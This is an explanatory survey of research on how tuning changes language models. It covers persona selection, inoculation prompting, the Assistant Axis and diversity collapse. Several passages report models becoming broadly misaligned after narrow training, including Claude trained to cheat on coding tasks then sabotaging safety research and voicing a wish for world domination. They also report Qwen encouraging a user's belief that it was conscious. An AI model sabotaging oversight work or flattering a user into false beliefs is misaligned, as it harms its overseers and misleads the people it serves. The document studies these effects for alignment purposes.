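| Careless programmer | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.56 | about 0.001 |
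| Malicious programmer | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.16 | over 0.998 |

A malicious programmer would presumably also give harmful advice about money or health, so the theory predicts that training on flawed code alone will worsen answers on unrelated subjects. If the request had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a security course, each of the three characters might comply with a probability of 0.9, so training would not change their weights.

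Adding a fourth character to the calculation, one who writes flawed code but is otherwise decent, would explain the training data as well as the malicious character does. Whether it ends up more probable than the malicious one depends on its starting weight, which nobody can measure in a real model. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. Real training also differs from exact Bayesian updating, which would make the malicious character almost certain after a handful of pairs.

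### Broad effects of narrow training

The predicted effect occurs, and researchers call it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained already tuned models on responses containing insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

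The educational condition matters most here because the model learned to write insecure code there too, so broad misalignment should also have appeared if producing bad code were enough to cause it. Marks and colleagues describe a similar finding from Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These wider changes did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating. They compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

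In a third example, which Marks and colleagues cite, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. An inference about who would use such names explains this better than the idea that bad training makes bad models, since archaic bird names have no moral content.

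Other results fit the persona selection model less neatly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on responses expressing unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The data contained nothing harmful, yet the models became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malicious intent in the data and shifts away from its usual helpful persona. Few people would have predicted this result from the persona selection model. Contrarian characters in fiction and on the web may tend to be hostile in other ways, but an account explains less than it appears to if people can find a suitable character for any outcome after the fact.

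A dataset about one narrow subject can change how a model behaves almost everywhere, so the small size of a training set, such as LIMA's, is weak evidence that its effects are limited.

### The same responses with a different prompt

Tan and colleagues use the effect of the prompt in a method they call inoculation prompting. Before training, they add a short system message that calls for the trait they do not want the model to pick up. They then train as usual and remove the message when testing.

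The simplest demonstration uses school mathematics problems with correct answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these responses, GPT-4.1 also uses Spanish and capitals when it answers ordinary chat requests. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers chat requests in English, still often in capitals. If the message is about capitals instead, the model answers in Spanish with almost no capitals. In another test, half the training responses are in Spanish and half in French. Training without an added message leads to about 60% Spanish and 40% French, but when the Spanish examples include the message about Spanish, the trained model reliably answers in French.

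The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks, or the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

Controls on the insecure-code data show that the effect depends on the message's content. A message stating that the model's code often has subtle errors worked. A meaningless string had no effect, and neither did a closely matched message that described a model that writes code but did not mention errors.

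Tan and colleagues explain this result without appealing to characters, although it looks like strong support for the persona selection model. A message that calls for Spanish makes Spanish responses less surprising, and training changes a model less when its predictions are already good. As in the earlier hiccups example, the upward push on a correct token is one minus its probability. If the message raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and training puts little of the habit into the weights that also handle other prompts. They also tested messages that call for a trait only if one knows an invented fact. As the explanation requires, these worked only after the model had been trained on the fact.

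The two accounts are compatible, since a response is surprising exactly when the currently favoured characters would be unlikely to give it. But the Spanish results suggest that the principle applies to more than personas, because a change of language follows the same pattern even though it implies very little about anybody's character.

Inoculation also doesn't erase the behaviour it suppresses. The inoculated models still gave broadly misaligned responses under some system messages, including one that merely stated that the model writes insecure code. Tan and colleagues cannot fully explain this, because that message did not appear in training and contains no request for anything malicious outside code.

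### Internal comparisons and the Assistant Axis

If tuning selects from what pretraining built, a base model and its tuned version should represent much the same things internally. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested this for emotions using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. The probes detected emotional content equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, although tuning had rearranged the layout of that activity. The paper counts this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result does support the idea that tuning reuses existing representations, but nearly any theory would predict that a model trained on human writing can recognize emotions. It also doesn't show which character the model plays or why.

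In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. They discarded responses that did not express the role, then averaged the activity at a middle layer over all tokens in the remaining responses to get one vector, a long list of numbers, for each role. They did the same for each model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant.

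Lu and colleagues then searched for the directions along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, the main direction had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The ordinary assistant lay almost at one end of this direction but towards the middle of the others. They define the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activity minus the average over the fully played roles. This axis points in roughly the same direction as the main one.

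Of the three models, only Gemma 2 27B had a published base version. The researchers compared its base and tuned versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The three main directions had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the vectors for individual roles were all above 0.99. However, activity at a given layer often has a large component that is the same whatever the text, which can raise these figures. The similarities for the main directions are probably more informative because the researchers subtracted the average across roles first.

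Both sets of numbers come from text that the tuned model wrote and the base model only read. The experiment therefore shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when reading, but not that it would write them. The token comparison has the same limitation. Gemma's base model may also have seen instruction data or chatbot transcripts in pretraining, in which case some of the similarity would not come from ordinary human writing.

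In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues added the axis from tuned models to the internal activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". When they pushed the activity towards the assistant end, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professions, and less often a religious purpose. The axis therefore already affects what base models write, but in them it stands for a kind of helpful human. Its association with being an AI seems to come later.

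### Movement along the axis in conversation

Researchers can also use the axis to check whether a tuned model stays in character. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tuned models' activity stayed in the usual assistant range when they helped with coding and writing. It moved well away from that range in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, for all three tuned models and all three simulated users.

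The researchers call this "drift", though the word suggests a slow build-up that their data only partly shows. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. So a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written. Conversations may end far from the assistant range mostly because the messages become steadily more personal or more insistent. In one case, a run of practical questions brought the activity back.

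A sceptic could object that the axis simply tracks the topic, since talk about grief reads differently from talk about code. Two findings count against that. The position after a first turn in which the model played a role correlated with how often it gave harmful responses to an unrelated second request (r = 0.39 to 0.52). That accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation, and the role itself mattered: angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. The other finding comes from intervening on the activity, with a rule called activation capping:

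h ← h + v × max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0)

Here h is the activity at a layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activity extends along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. The rule raises ⟨h, v⟩ to τ when it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. Applying the rule to several layers at once reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

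In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later encouraged the belief. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen kept hedging, which would be hard to explain if the axis tracked only the topic. Still, the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model at the time.

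### Where the account may fall short

Several findings, most clearly those about skills, suggest that tuning does more than select from what the base model already learned. A model has to learn the exact syntax that its developer uses for calling outside tools, which no character in the pretraining data knows. Marks and colleagues accept this and describe it as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. Their description preserves the view that tuning selects a persona, but not the view that all the model's knowledge comes from pretraining. How often tuning teaches new skills is unsettled. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

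Minder and colleagues (2025) also compared the internal activity of base and tuned models, and found some features that exist only in the tuned model. These made up less than 1% of all features, but such features often relate to refusals, false information and the markers of the chat template, which are central to how an assistant behaves. Features carried over from pretraining may also be easier for researchers to interpret. If so, the features identified so far would make tuning seem to change the model less than it does.

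Some outputs do not resemble any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it is, answered that it is not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model learned both that the Assistant answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and that it is knowledgeable, but failed to combine these conflicting traits into a believable character. They compare this to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions. The explanation is reasonable for a single case, but similar explanations could reconcile almost any odd response with the theory, so it needs independent evidence that the model had learned both traits.

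One of their own experiments is harder to reconcile with pure selection. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, one that the model tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid. The text stops just before the result. The model continued with the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test. No assistant is speaking at that point, so tuning must have changed how the model predicts events, and not only which character it plays. The experiment doesn't show whether the Assistant's traits spread into other text or the model acquired preferences that do not belong to any character.

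Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but they leave open whether tuning also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. They are also unsure whether this will hold in future. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it has in chess and Go, so a model that gets more of it may depend less on characters from its pretraining. Developers substantially increased this training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became a worse guide that year. This is their impression, and they did not measure it. The Assistant Axis study cannot confirm it, because Lu and colleagues used models without reasoning training or, in Qwen's case, with the reasoning mode switched off.

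## Why tuned models give fewer different answers

If tuning selects one character from the many that a base model can write, it should also make the model's answers to the same prompt more alike. The figures in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) imply that Qwen3-8B, a tuned model from Alibaba, gave only about 18 different answers when researchers asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue. This loss of variety, or narrowing, is harmful only if the missing answers were good. Narrowing has several possible causes, and the best-known early example led many people to blame the wrong one.

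### Wording, meaning and stance

Suppose a user asks a model several times, "Should the city close its centre to cars?" The answers "Yes, the air would be cleaner" and "I think so, because it would cut pollution" differ only in wording. "Yes, the streets would be safer" differs in meaning because it gives another reason for the same stance. "No, the shops would lose customers" differs in stance. Most studies use several measures because a model can lose one of these kinds of variety and keep another.

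To measure variety of wording, researchers count the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of responses. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, use a version that corrects for length:

wording variety = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

Here U is the number of distinct sequences, T is the total number of sequences, and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in T random draws from V possibilities.

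Researchers measure variety of meaning by comparing the responses' embeddings, the lists of numbers that Yun and colleagues also used in their chat template experiments. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, so 0 means no variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, also convert these similarities into the Vendi score, an effective number of different responses. For 16 responses, the Vendi score ranges from 1, when all are the same, to 16, when they have nothing in common.

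Embeddings can miss disagreement, because a sentence and its negation are about the same thing. Both studies therefore add a classifier that estimates whether one response entails or contradicts another. Karouzos and colleagues compute:

logical variety = 1 − average of (p(entailment) − p(contradiction))

A score near 0 means the responses imply one another, and a score above 1 means they mostly conflict. This score comes closest to measuring stance, but two stories with different endings also contradict each other, even if neither expresses a stance.

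*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to one prompt are the same. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible responses. Across the three kinds of continuation in the hiccups example, it is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375 for the base model and 0.815 for the tuned model. One divided by the collision probability gives the effective number of equally likely responses, here 2.7 and 1.2.

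These measures can apply within one prompt or across prompts. A model that gives one fixed answer to each question, but different answers to different questions, has no variety within a prompt but plenty across them. Kirk and colleagues measure variety within a prompt by scoring 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and averaging the scores. They measure variety across prompts by pooling one response from each prompt. Low variety across prompts would mean that a model's texts resemble each other whatever the subject.

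Researchers disagree on how far to trust these scores. Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant (2021) as evidence that the measures match human judgements of variety well, while Karouzos and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that automatic measures lag behind human judgement.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) reports that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, answered the question "Are bugs real?" almost every time by saying that there was no one answer. It often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. But when the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat distribution, even flatter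 than davinci's.

Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.0099, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.0001. At 1.9, about half the probability goes to the unsuitable tokens and only a tenth to the sensible alternatives.

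janus also edited the model's answers partway through and let it continue. The text would accommodate the edit and then usually return to the same ending, sometimes word for word, about how each individual must decide whether bugs are real. A low temperature alone does not explain this, since janus found no such fixed endings in the base model even at low temperatures.

The post originally attributed all of this to RLHF and had RLHF in its title. After publication, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI had used supervised tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the assumption.

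*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from the same company, Conjecture, reports that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not favour 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model, davinci, did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models. The post also returns to a story that text-davinci-002 had kept ending early by having the narrator leave. At a temperature of 0.3, davinci had him leave in six of ten attempts, so tuning need not explain that ending.

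The follow-up also began with a flawed comparison, using davinci as the base model until commenters pointed out that both tuned models descend from code-davinci-002. Another commenter objected to using next-token entropy to measure variety. If a model can tell a story in many ways but always ends it at a wedding party, the entropy may be high even though the stories are alike in the way that matters. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much more uniform than text-davinci-002's. The objection fits *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which reports that supervised tuning and reward-based training affect the variety of token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently.

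The episode shows that supervised tuning can produce strong narrowing, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF does too. The two tuned models differ in training data as well as method, and OpenAI published little about either. Some of the highly rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 may also have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case supervised tuning would have copied those models' narrowness. Attributing narrowing to a stage of training requires comparing copies of a model from before and after that stage, with everything else the same.

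### RLHF against supervised tuning

In an early comparison of this kind, Kirk and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on some 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it further with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They sampled from both the supervised version and the final RLHF version at a temperature of 1. The RLHF version's responses to the same post varied substantially less. Across different posts, the reduction was smaller and appeared on only some of the measures. However, the RLHF version did better than the supervised version on kinds of text it had not trained on, such as news articles.

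Kirk and colleagues also compared supervised and RLHF versions of a model trained to follow general instructions. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found no meaningful difference in variety between the two. One possible reason is that the supervised version's responses were already less varied, because it had learned from responses written by text-davinci-003, which was itself trained with RLHF. The study supports the claim that RLHF can narrow the range of a model's responses, but the size of the effect depends on how much the supervised stage has already narrowed it.

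### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tracked how varied outputs were through each stage of training, using 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines of development.

- The Think line learns to reason at length before answering. Its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follow.
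- The Instruct line goes through the same three stages but answers directly. Its supervised data, about 2.2 million examples, comes from more sources, including several GPT models.
- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six variants with different rewards.

Each model gave 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested questions about values. For models that reason before answering, only the final answer counted. The table shows how much each training stage reduced or increased the variety of meaning in the responses, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

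| Line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The effect of DPO evidently depends on the training that came before it. On XSum, a test of summarizing news articles, the base model scored 0.451 for variety of meaning. After supervised tuning, the Instruct model scored 0.282 and the Think model 0.090. DPO then reduced the Instruct model's score to 0.083 and the Think model's to 0.064. DPO can also increase variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct model's score from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.078.

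Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, and not only the method, determines where the narrowing happens. They suspect that learning from just two teacher models narrowed the Think line. This is plausible, but the comparison has a serious confound. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after supervised tuning, which had already removed 62% of the variety, rather than from the base model. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of supervised tuning, the second of which raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Nobody knows what the Instruct data would have done to the base model directly. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery partly reflects retraining an already narrow model.

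The result for RL-Zero also needs some caution. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they got only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. If training barely changed accuracy, a small change in variety is not surprising. The variants also differed widely on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where three of the six lost 44% to 51% of their variety and the other three lost almost none.

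Measures of variety in wording and in meaning often moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, the Think line's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading a few samples could easily miss this narrowing because the wording differs each time. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety of meaning, but its responses still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct line's did not. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether the Think model expressed several real positions or was inconsistent.

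The researchers tested whether reasoning first causes the narrowing by starting each of the Think models' responses with an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered without reasoning. They report that this did not restore variety on any task and conclude that the narrowing lies in the weights. Their figures for summaries do not fit that conclusion. When the finished Think model skipped its reasoning, variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. The conclusion holds for most other tasks, but the test left the chat template in place, and a template can reduce variety by itself.

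### Losing wrong answers and losing good ones

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives fewer different answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the responses. They measure how much the responses to a prompt vary in meaning, first across all 16 responses and then across only the correct ones. For example, if variety falls by 0.10 across all responses and by 0.06 across the correct ones, they count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

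| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Completing Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, then, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that did not work. But this finding depends on how variety is measured. General embeddings are not very sensitive to how a program works, and when the researchers compared the structure of correct programs instead, the Think model's programs looked rather uniform. The calculation may also understate narrowing in general, because it needs at least two correct responses to a prompt. The base model produces two less often on hard problems, and those problems may allow more varied solutions.

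There is no program to sort good responses from bad for stories and questions of value. A judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the tuned models had lost about 63% of the variety. A person who wants one story is probably better off with the tuned model. But someone who wants twenty story ideas, or a fair picture of the positions people hold on a contested question, loses variety that ratings of single responses don't measure.

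### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Narrowing also matters when software can generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt at it succeeds. A narrow model always solves the first problem and never the second, while a varied model solves each with a probability of 0.3 per attempt. With one attempt per problem, the narrow model scores 50% and the varied model averages 30%. With 16 attempts per problem, the narrow model still scores 50%, but the varied model averages 99.7%.

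Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found this reversal in reasoning models. Models trained with verifiable rewards solved fewer problems than their own base models when both had many attempts. Training therefore seems to have made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones, which supports the view that tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already do.

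This inference has two problems. First, a base model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and on problems with short numerical answers, some of those successes will be lucky guesses. Second, raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two would in practice be a new ability, even if the right solution always had some probability. Pass@k at large k therefore measures what a model can produce at all, which can be quite different from what it can do reliably.

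Later results show the same trade-off at other stages of training, so reinforcement learning is not its only source. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) uses 500 mathematics problems to compare three versions of a model after different amounts of supervised tuning.

| Supervised tuning | Token entropy | Correct on first attempt | Correct in at least one of k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
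| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The most heavily trained version did best with one attempt, but the moderately trained version did better with several. In the Olmo 3 study, the finished Think model solved 87.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, compared with 81.2% for the Instruct model. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model solved 98.2% and the Think model 95.7%. Every model solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts, which leaves little room to compare them. All of these models are small, and 16 attempts may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues describe.

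Another way to use several attempts is voting, which means taking the most common final answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's score by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, since two Olmo models both had an accuracy of about 49% on them. The one with twice as much variety among its correct responses gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered, so the more varied model probably had more scattered errors too. Karouzos and colleagues instead credit the variety of correct responses, but different routes to the same answer do not add votes for it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception.

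### A preference for typical text

The reweighting formula explains how preference training can turn a slight preference among judges into near certainty. Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified one such preference, which they call typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, people tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this bias as a preference for familiar text over novel text, and attributes the resulting collapse to the data as much as to the algorithm.

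Suppose the reward for a response is its true quality plus a small bonus for being typical, α × log p_start. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

p_opt is proportional to p_start^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so an answer that starts out three times as common as an equally good alternative ends up nine times as common. An α of 0.1 is such a small bias that judges would choose the more common answer only 53% of the time. With the same bias and a β of 0.05, that answer would end up 27 times as common.

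When two good answers have exactly the same reward, the optimum leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In practice, typicality bias makes such ties rare and favours the more common answer. Collecting more judgements would not remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what people prefer would include it.

Typicality bias does not directly explain the largest single loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 study. That loss occurred when the Think model learned from the outputs of two other models, and no person compared responses at that stage. The bias could have entered indirectly, if those two models had themselves trained on human preferences. It could have entered text-davinci-002 more directly, since labellers' top ratings decided which model outputs went into its supervised data.

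### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke, the user writes something like "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", and software then picks one of the five at random according to the stated probabilities. Even a model that usually tells the same joke can give varied answers this way, because the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones. The model can also read the jokes it has already listed and avoid repeating them, which is impossible when each joke comes from a separate run.

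It is less clear whether the stated probabilities add anything. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows coverage (presumably the share of valid answers found) when models could list up to 100 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| List all answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
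| System-message version, without probabilities | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| System-message version, with probabilities (the original method) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth. The plain request for all answers did better than the original method with both models. Most of the benefit on this test therefore seems to come from asking for a list. The test provides little evidence about jokes or stories, where nobody can list all the valid answers in advance.

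Training can also reward variety directly. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* puts a line such as "You are role 3" in the system message, generates one response for each of six roles, and rewards each response for how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar other response. A response gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on what the original model produced for the same prompt. Without that condition, the model could earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed text. After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 responses, and its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points.

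These results are good evidence that further training does not have to trade variety against quality. However, the six prompts differ slightly in their role numbers, so the method produces variety across prompts that a user would regard as the same. Without a role number, the model is supposed to return to its usual behaviour. The main measure of success is also close to what the training rewarded.

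### Models that are too varied

To judge whether a model is too narrow, we need a standard for how varied its answers should be. Skobelev and colleagues use the variety of a target population, such as the people who answered a survey. Their collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. At R = 1 the model is as varied as the target, at R = 2 it has half as many effective choices as the target, and below 1 it is too varied.

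Their theory shows that supervised tuning on limited data can err in either direction. If one trains many models on different samples from the same target, the average ratio is:

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(target)

The variance measures how much the models differ from one another, and the bias is the gap between their average and the target. These two terms can only raise R. Suppose the target is a fair coin, and each model learns from two tosses and copies their frequencies exactly. Half the models get one head and one tail and learn the right probabilities, but the other half get the same result twice and assign it a probability of 1. The average collision probability is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so R is 1.5, even though the models are right on average.

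The alignment term is twice the sum, over all answers, of the target's probability times the bias. It can be negative, which is how a model becomes too varied. For example, a target might give one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, while a model that has learned almost nothing gives each half the time. The model's collision probability is 0.5 and the target's is 0.82, so R is about 0.6. Skobelev and colleagues observed this in small transformers that they trained from random weights on an artificial language. The models were too varied with the fewest examples, and with more they became too narrow before approaching the target.

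They then further tuned four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on real survey answers. The prompts described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before this training, three of the models gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but training on a small amount of survey data raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

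On programming problems, the two Gemma models initially produced too little variety and the two Qwen models too much, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. More training on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. The Qwen models' extra variety may partly come from incorrect programs, because the human solutions had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model), computed with natural logarithms. A model that closely matches the target's whole distribution must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without matching the distribution. If 90% of a group answers yes and a model answers no 90% of the time, its collision ratio is exactly 1.

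## What the output probabilities mean after tuning

It matters what a model's probabilities mean, as well as how varied its answers are. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, that could mean 70% of people would say yes, that the model is 70% confident in the answer, or only that it will write "yes" in 70% of samples.

### One offer, three meanings

Suppose somebody offers Dana £30 out of £100, and neither of them gets anything if she refuses. Suppose also that 70% of people in her position accept. The prompt describes the offer and asks whether Dana accepts.

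In Dana's case, all three meanings give the same number for an ideal base model. The prompt contains no other information about her, so the share of people who accept is also the best forecast for her, and sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces that share. On questions of fact, the share and the confidence can differ even before tuning, because a misconception that 70% of people hold deserves little confidence. A base model's probability reflects the share if the frame looks like a street survey, and the confidence if it looks like a reference work.

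Suppose that judges prefer "yes" to "no" 60% of the time and preference training uses β = 0.1. At the optimum, the probability of "yes" rises from 70% to 99%. The model may still contain information about how people behave, but a researcher can no longer estimate the share from the probability of "yes".

| Meaning | Ideal base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who accept | 70%, from the probability of "yes" | 70%, if it answers "about 70%" when asked for the share |
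| Confidence that Dana accepts | 70%, from the same probability | Moderate, if it says "probably" |
| How often the model says "yes" | 70% | 99% |

The third meaning is true by definition for any model sampled at a temperature of 1, but the other two need outside evidence. Checking the share requires asking many people, and checking the confidence requires collecting many answers that the model gave with 70% confidence and counting how many were right.

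### Predicting what people choose

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well base and tuned models predict human choices. They used 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a tuned model from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions people had made in four kinds of multi-round games. In bargaining, players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller's messages about a product. In negotiation, two players haggle over a price. The fourth kind consists of two games in which both players choose between two options at the same time, for ten rounds. One of these is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

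Each model received the game's rules and its history up to a decision. The researchers took the model's probabilities for the words naming the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people did, and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They also ran the comparison on 2,416 single-round games and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

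| Task | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, but tuned models did better on one-shot games and lotteries. Tuned models also did better in the first round of the longer games, winning the comparisons 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

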